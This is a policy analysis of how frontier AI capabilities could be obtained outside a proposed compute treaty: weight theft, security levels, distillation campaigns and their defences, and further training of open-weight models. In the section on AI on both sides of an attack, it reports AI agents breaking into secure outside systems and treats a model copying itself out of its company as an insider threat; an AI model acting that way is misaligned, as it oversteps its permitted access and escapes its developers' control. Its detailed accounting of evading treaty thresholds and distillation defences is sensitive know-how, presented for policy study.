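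The same review criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague indication of how much it should spend on containment, and no measurable threshold for judging whether the measures work. A harsher outside assessment, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published two months after Anthropic's announcement, states that no company meets SL3. However, Anthropic was measuring itself against its own standard, and a company that intends to stop OC3 attackers may still lack some of the measures RAND considers necessary.

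According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. The report adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic about the lower security levels. They think most frontier developers may already have many of the basic measures, and companies could probably begin on SL3 now. This supports the view that SL3 is achievable but doesn't show that anyone has reached it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, including protection against theft.

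Nobody in these sources claims to have reached SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier companies, wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to do so. Under its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), companies would develop and run their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights would stay in enclaves, each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from copying the weights over the network, even if every other defence failed. For larger transfers, staff would carry encrypted storage devices between buildings.

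Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several locations infeasible, so a developer that spread its training widely might find it harder to protect the resulting model. They also point to gaps in today's chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check the code they run, and commercial security designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add new security features. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

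The standard is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose models would be especially attractive to rival states. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the task force keeps to its schedule, the models that most need SL5 could therefore arrive before SL5 does.

A model offered to the public is even harder to isolate, because customers need access to it. In 2024, RAND didn't think ordinary commercial products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for more research on running public services at SL5.

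### Known leaks and thefts

The public record contains very few cases. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports that Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024 of a model approaching GPT-4's performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count those leaks as thefts.

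Attackers have reached other valuable material at companies that take security seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. RAND mentions a hacking group that stole Microsoft source code in 2022 and an earlier attack in which hackers could have altered Google's source code. Companies may guard frontier weights more closely, so these breaches don't prove that anyone could have stolen them, but they make it hard to assume the weights are safe.

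On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights illegally, and asked how they defend against such attempts. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. She contrasts this with the many cases OpenAI and Anthropic have reported of Chinese companies training on answers from the two developers' models. Critics often call this theft, although the weights never leave the developer.

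A thief who stole a model's weights could match that model's capability overnight, but would not gain the chips, staff or ability to train the next one. Khanna warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. That is too strong if the lead includes those resources, though it is closer to the truth for one model's capability.

Good defence is probably part of the reason the list of thefts is short, since amateurs and ordinary criminals may fail to get past it. But developers' statements suggest that they are less well protected against states, so defence alone is a poor explanation for why no state thefts are known.

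Poor detection is more plausible with weight theft, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Private companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that might reveal a theft, and a company that does discover one may have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

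The lack of public cases of stolen weights is decent evidence that criminals haven't often succeeded, but weak evidence about states. A criminal group would probably want to sell the weights, demand a ransom or offer a service based on them, and any of these could expose the theft. An intelligence agency could instead use a stolen model privately for years.

It is also possible that few attackers have tried very hard to steal weights. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent AI progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rivals American ones. Developers who can get that far without stolen weights have less reason to steal them. This explanation weakens as companies keep better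 models to themselves, because outsiders can get those models only by stealing them.

Better reporting would help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts only thefts that cause death or injury. Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that let the owner recognise a stolen copy. They found these cheap and reasonably robust, but a watermark helps only if someone can examine the copy, and a state that had stolen the model would be unlikely to allow that.

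### AI on both sides of an attack

RAND defined its attackers largely by how many skilled people they have. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could make headcount a weaker guide to what an attacker can do. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, an agent producing 50 tokens a second continuously would cost less than $22 a day, and a hundred of them less than $800,000 a year. If agents could do the work of security professionals, a group with an OC3 budget could afford the workforce of an OC4 operation. But more capable models may cost more per token, and nobody has shown that agents can replace a whole team of security professionals. Agents also can't supply a state's legal cover, its access to communications networks or its spies.

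The technical side of stealing weights is changing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the models' cyber skills are growing fast, but its tests don't measure the odds of breaking into a well-defended AI company.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses in their own systems and look for suspicious activity. A frontier developer has an advantage because it can use its best model before anyone else, but it still has to fix the weaknesses the model finds. RAND also stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, a model that is excellent at finding software flaws does little about a bribed employee. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about threats to companies' research secrets, human intelligence came top. This includes recruiting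 staff and drawing information out of them.

Agents also create new risks inside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to much of the code may show restricted information to staff who shouldn't see it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. This concern has some basis, since Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their own agents broke into secure outside systems, and that Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour.

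The biggest change is probably in the middle of RAND's scale, because the most capable states already had experts and tools, and amateurs may be unable to get a strong model that lacks safeguards. A well-funded criminal group that obtained one could become much more dangerous, so a company that had prepared for OC3 might face an attacker whose technical skill is closer to OC4. A successful theft could add to the problem, since the stolen model might itself be good at hacking and its developer would no longer control it.

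### The chips needed to run a stolen model

Stolen weights are useless without enough memory to hold them. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each:

10^12 weights × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes = 1,000 gigabytes

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 of them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the text the model is working on. That cluster would be right at the registration limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. At two bytes per weight, the model would need at least 25 H100s. At half a byte, it would fit on seven, usually with some loss of quality.

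A single copy may be enough for a small group with a narrow purpose. It can also work on several requests at once, though the hardware limits how many. The model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10^12 operations in this example. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They could produce at most about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for 160 agents at 50 tokens per second each.

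Ten thousand such agents would need about 63 clusters, or 1,000 H100s, which would have cost more than $30 million in 2025. The number of chips needed could well be several times higher, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they generate text, and agents also have to read documents and keep track of long conversations. But many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation but not the memory needed for a copy.

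Running the stolen model would also be expensive. At RAND's 2024 price, 10,000 agents working continuously would cost up to $216,000 a day, or almost $80 million a year, which is about what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A state with its own data centres could divert some of them to the stolen model. A private group would have to buy or rent chips. If it rented them, the cloud provider might notice that it was running stolen weights. If it bought a thousand chips, its site would be around the size at which Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors would find it.

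## Training on another model's answers

Anyone who can open an account with an AI company can question its model and save the answers. An evader can then distill those answers into another model without a break-in, but that model must already be a competent language model, and the evader needs enough chips to train it further.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software that runs the model then picks one. In the classical form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. At each position in a text, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

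loss = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra" and 7% to "Sydney". From that one position, the student learns both the right answer and the most plausible wrong one.

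AI companies make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models by training them on the probabilities the larger model assigns to possible next words. Outsiders usually can't do this because commercial services don't give customers those probabilities, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Outsiders instead fine-tune the student on the teacher's text. They collect prompts, send them to the teacher, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the good ones token by token:

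loss = −Σ log p_S(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

In this formula, x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t of the teacher's answer. The student sees only the token the teacher produced and nothing about the alternatives, so it learns less from each example. Examples are more useful if they include a reasoning trace, the working that many models write out before a final answer. According to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often the hardest part.

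A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Software can check a sum or a piece of code, but an essay or a plan needs a grader, and a strong model can mark it against a list of criteria. The student then learns from its own text and gets only the marks from the teacher. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models this way on a large scale, because it would cost too much and the marks are unreliable.

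Newer methods combine these roles. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student consults a teacher while it practises long tasks, and training then scores the student's own attempts in light of that advice. Tested without the teacher, the student succeeded on 59.8% of tasks, compared with 55.4% for a version that only imitated the teacher's responses and 47.5% for one that consulted the teacher but used ordinary reinforcement learning without the distillation step.

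### What a customer of a closed model can see

The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini withhold the full reasoning trace from customers and return a summary of it with the complete final answer, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). Google used to show Gemini's reasoning. Interconnects suggests that Google stopped because it feared distillation.

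Experts disagree about whether distillers get the hidden reasoning anyway. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that they do. Lambert believes Chinese developers do extract reasoning text, and that their training data would be very hard to use without it. Javaheri and colleagues cite research that recovered hidden reasoning word for word from commercial services. That research doesn't prove any company has extracted reasoning this way, but it makes Sokhansanj's confidence look premature.

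Customers cannot sample every model or ability a company has developed. A company may keep its best model for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, described in its August risk report, or offer certain abilities only to approved organisations. A public model that refuses dangerous requests also provides little training data about them unless the distiller gets past the refusals. An evader who wants a model for these restricted or dangerous uses may therefore find distillation least useful for the abilities they most need.

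### How close students have come

The first well-known attempts were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially judged the fine-tuned models to be about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover, because the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style.

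*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, examined the classical form more systematically. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training at first, but ordinary training catches up once the student has enough data and computation. The study also found that when the teacher is far more capable than the student, making the teacher stronger can make the student worse.

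Using reasoning models as teachers improved the results considerably. In early 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its reasoning model R1. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same starting model, without R1's answers, the model scored only 47%.

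Javaheri and colleagues got the opposite result with small models. They trained each student on the same mathematics questions by distillation or by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning worked better in almost every case. The difference may come from the teachers. R1 was much stronger than its students could easily have become through reinforcement learning, while most students in the newer experiments learned from a model with 14 billion weights. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone in those experiments, though the team had the resources to test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

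The combination works because the two methods improve different things. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the student solves a problem 2% of the time, it has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which reinforcement learning can reward. There is nothing to reward if the student never solves the problem. Distillation can train the student to solve such problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then train it to solve them most of the time.

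Students still don't learn everything equally well. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measures the share of the gap between an untrained student and its teacher that distillation closes:

gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student model with less than a billion weights, trained to write summaries, closed 92% of the gap on length but only 12% on faithfulness to the source text. This resembles the pattern from 2023, when the form of the answers was easier to copy than their accuracy, though a tiny model isn't a good guide to what a large one can learn.

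### What the teacher can't supply

Much of a distilled model's ability can come from the student model's earlier training. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. They used the examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights and had already been fully pretrained. Nobody could have built a model of that quality from 10,750 examples alone, so an evader must also pretrain a student model or download one.

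The gains are also "very jagged", according to Interconnects, with large improvements when a developer lacks a training programme for a skill and the teacher is far ahead in it. Lambert gives advanced physics problems as an example. A distiller who wants a broadly capable model has to know which skills are missing and write prompts for each. Sampling a hundred thousand coding tasks is unlikely to improve the model much in biology.

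Lambert reports that the leading open projects have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. Answers from some teachers make students worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. An inexperienced team could therefore waste much of its budget on a poor choice of teacher, even with access to the best model.

After training on the teacher's answers, the student still needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Generating those attempts takes most of the chip time, and the teacher can't do it for the student, so distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it. According to Lokmat Times, a White House memorandum of April 2026 conceded that distilled models may not fully match the originals, though they can look competitive on selected benchmarks. This leaves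 open whether further training can make a student better than its teacher.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed public figures in February. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers used services that resell access. Euronext (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two most senior members of the Senate Banking Committee.

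| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, acceptable answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

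MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. "Agentic" skills are the skills AI agents need. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* is the source for Alibaba's targets.

According to the letter, the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, and plenty of ordinary customers use Claude that much. The exchanges were probably spread less evenly than that, but the average helps explain why a provider has to compare accounts with one another to find a campaign of this kind.

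Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Unlike a thief with one stolen version, a distiller with working accounts can switch to the next model on the day it comes out. But the distiller depends on a company that keeps records and wants to catch it, which should discourage an evader who cares mainly about secrecy. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and Moonshot's to people whose details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

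OpenAI has made similar complaints. According to Just Security, it told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. In a February letter to lawmakers, which WYSU (2026) quotes, it objected to China "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

The US government endorsed the accusations in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four developers that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

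The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 appeared. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several periods. Either way, the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

China denies the accusations. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own strength in technology. An embassy spokesperson called the advisory an attack on China's AI industry, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. The companies didn't immediately respond to reporters.

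Chinese officials seem to have taken a different position in private. The Straits Times reports that US officials raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

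The Reuters investigation, published in November 2026, relied on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe universities and companies using American models to write training data, often for smaller, specialised models. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese. Chinese government policies encourage distillation in manufacturing but don't tell companies to distil American models. Much of this evidence comes from researchers' own published descriptions of their methods. It shows that the practice is common in China, but provides little information about the fraudulent accounts or how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models.

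### What the answers cost

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published the cost of a campaign, but a rough calculation gives the scale. It assumes that each of 16 million exchanges returned 5,000 tokens and that the distiller paid $20 per million tokens:

16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

80,000 million tokens × $20 per million = $1.6 million

Both the length and the price are assumptions. Interconnects uses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise the total to between 160 and 400 billion tokens and the cost to between $3.2 million and $8 million. Prompts cost extra, and agentic work involves long prompts. But the agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, which would lower the price.

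Even $8 million is only about a quarter of the $31 million that Rahman estimates the hardware for a covert run at 10^25 FLOP would cost. But Rahman's evader ends up with a pretrained model, while the distiller gets text for improving a model it already owns.

Training on that text takes little computation compared with pretraining. A student with 70 billion weights would need about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP to process 80 billion tokens once, by the formula C = 6ND. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could finish in about 25 days at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The run would be above the 10^22 FLOP at which their treaty requires approval and monitoring, but below its cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. A run on 400 billion tokens would exceed the cap. Reinforcement learning would add computation, possibly a lot.

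### How much distillation contributed to Chinese models

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes the more modest claim that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

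The advisory's main evidence for the strongest version of this claim is the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't prove the claim, because a company may spend a lot of effort on something that helps only a little. A convincing test would compare a model trained with the American data to the same model trained without it, but nobody has published such a comparison for the leading Chinese models.

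Sceptics point to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's most powerful models but accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Sokhansanj thinks this may be no more than other AI companies do. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. According to Interconnects, the 150,000 exchanges will probably have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

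This is a good argument about Claude but a weaker one about distillation as a whole. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own services, and the agencies say DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok. Even a small number of exchanges can matter if they teach the student model a skill it lacks.

The argument about how developers now train models is stronger. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without such data, although the training was less efficient. The post also points out that American companies pay human experts to write solutions. Chinese companies could do the same, but copying from models is much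 cheaper.

Lambert likewise thinks that distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He contradicts the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as he thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had much influence on K3.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, while Lambert has helped build open models using synthetic data and, according to the blog post, Zyphra distils too. Even so, Lambert thinks the tokens Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens.

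Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, particularly in agentic coding, the focus of the largest campaigns. But the available evidence doesn't show that they couldn't have built competitive models without it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Interconnected, a separate blog, predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and that it would most hurt independent developers that lack the large technology companies' own data.

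All six companies already had researchers, chips and pretrained models when they started. A private group without these would gain much less from the same 16 million answers.

### Is distillation theft?

Politicians and AI companies often call distillation theft, but American law mostly doesn't support them. Sokhansanj reviews the possible claims. Copyright could protect a model's software, but distillation copies only the outputs, which aren't protected unless a person contributed enough to them to count as their author. Patents don't fit well either, since a distiller doesn't need to use any patented method.

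A trade-secret claim has a better chance. But the owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and a company that sells its model's answers to anyone with an account can hardly call them secret. The company could reply that mass collection through false accounts reveals far more than any normal customer would learn. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website. That case also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, so Sokhansanj doubts that it helps AI companies much.

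Distillers often break the provider's terms of service, which is normally a breach of contract, not hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose. Getting back in after a ban is legally riskier. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions under the act for using other people's credentials to log in to a public website. A company that uses false identities to evade a provider's ban might therefore face civil or even criminal liability for how it got the answers, though not for training on them.

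Export controls restrict chips, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that they don't cover unauthorised distillation. Congress and the Trump administration have considered new laws and sanctions. For an evader outside American jurisdiction, the immediate obstacle is still the provider's own defences.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Providers can check who their customers are and look for unusual account activity. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the joint advisory, including constant use without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and many accounts acting in coordination. The agencies also want AI companies and cloud providers to share what they find, since a campaign spread across several companies may look harmless to each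 one.

Stricter checks take up legitimate users' time and reduce their privacy. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often used those routes. Wrongly flagging honest customers is a bigger worry. If distillers ran 25,000 of a hypothetical provider's 10 million accounts, a detector might catch 90% of those accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It would then flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

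The agencies suggest that providers quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models or alter their answers. An honest engineer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse code without knowing why. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes, because otherwise their tests could be measuring the wrong model, but they don't recommend this for ordinary customers.

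Hiding the reasoning affects everyone who uses the model, and it seems to achieve less than providers hoped. Javaheri and colleagues found that rough reconstructions of a teacher's reasoning, based only on summaries and final answers, were about as useful to a student as the full traces once the student was also trained with reinforcement learning. The reconstructions had to give the student useful steps to practise, but they didn't have to match the hidden reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues also found that students learned a non-trivial amount from commercial models' summaries (*The Distillation Game*, 2026).

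A provider could leave out important steps to hinder distillation, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs those steps as much as a distiller does. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of altering outputs and found none that gave strong protection with little harm to users.

The best-studied way of altering answers is antidistillation sampling. At each token, the provider's software uses a substitute student model to estimate which choices would make a real student worse, and favours those. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines settings in which this cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost so much accuracy, and the protection may not last. When Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning to training on altered answers, students caught up almost completely, even when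 the alterations had reduced the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%. Only the most extreme setting, which reduced it by 86%, had a lasting effect. The student in that experiment had only half a billion weights, so a large model might behave differently.

Allouah and colleagues describe the contest mathematically. Let v be the value of an answer for training a student. The provider's best policy is to make valuable answers rarer, and the distiller's is to give more weight to the valuable answers that still get through:

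provider: released probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)

distiller: training weight ∝ released probability × e^(ηv)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A higher λ means stronger protection but takes the model further from its normal answers, and a higher η means the distiller is more selective. Earlier tests were designed as if distillers would treat every answer alike. When Allouah and colleagues let students be selective, the students' accuracy against the leading defences was roughly 50% higher. The defences also slow the teacher down. On a set of school mathematics problems, the leading one made it about 2.9 times slower, while a simpler one that the team designed made it 1.6 times slower.

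Other defences leave the answer correct but change how the model expresses it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites good reasoning to make it less useful for training, which lowered the scores of even fairly capable students. However, Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can noticeably damage the quality of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of answers to suspicious queries. This worked well only when at least three-quarters of the student's training examples had the altered style, and it did almost nothing at half or below. A distiller could also undo much of the effect by using a capable model to rewrite the answers.

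Secretly altered answers could still make distillation slower and more expensive, since the distiller has to check everything it collects. That may deter a small group, but it is unlikely to stop a large company that can compare answers from several teacher models and run its own reinforcement learning.

The most reliable defence is to keep a model off the market, or at least to offer it only inside the developer's own products. According to Interconnects, some companies may do this with their best models, but no leading developer will soon give up selling general access because the business is too important. Even if developers did withhold their models, a distiller could use open-weight ones. Lambert thinks these are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT as teachers. Anyone who runs one can see all of its reasoning and every token probability, without a provider monitoring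 their use.

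## Further training of openly released models

An evader who downloads an open-weight model gets the product of a large training run for little more than the cost of storing the files. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, published in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is nearly ten times what the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow for a new model. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a covert run of about that size would cost $31 million, which the downloader saves.

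Downloading an openly released model is usually legal. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 under a licence that permits use, modification and distribution, according to TechInformed. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the largest products must carry its branding, but neither condition applies to internal use. The evader therefore breaks no law until it exceeds a limit on further training or does something illegal with the result. Unlike a thief or a distiller, it also has no victim or service provider who might notice its activity.

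### How developers adapt a finished model

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and memory is often a bigger problem than computation. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must hold gradients and a running record of earlier gradients as well as the weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16,000 gigabytes, more than twelve times MIRI's registration limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

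Low-rank adapters avoid most of this. The developer leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model with small adapters might just fit within the unregistered memory. Computation falls by less, from about six operations per weight per token to about four, because the error signal still has to pass back through the whole model.

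Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must also generate the attempts it trains on. This adds about two operations per weight to the usual six, and more if the developer discards some of the attempts.

Epoch AI's figures for published models give an idea of how much computation leading developers spend on further training. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on it, took 4.0 × 10^24 in total. The additional 7 × 10^23 is about a fifth of the original computation. V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and this version of R1 scores 142. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on the same index.

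Moonshot used proportionately more compute. Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, took 4.2 × 10^24, or 40% more. The score rose from 141 to 146, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Reasoning models also write much more text before they answer, so part of these gains comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model.

### How far open models trail the frontier

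Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day in that period by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap in score was eight points.

The four-month figure is based on a lenient test, in which an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the simulations that Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

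Epoch AI gives two reasons why even the longer estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, and the index excludes models without enough public test results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the general gap at four to eight months, based on outside data.

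A single score can hide a serious weakness because strength in other subjects offsets it. If an open model were three months behind in nine skills and thirteen months behind in a tenth, its average lag would be only four months, but someone who needed the tenth skill would still face the thirteen-month lag.

Cybersecurity is the best-documented example. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated multi-step attacks, it was only about level with Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

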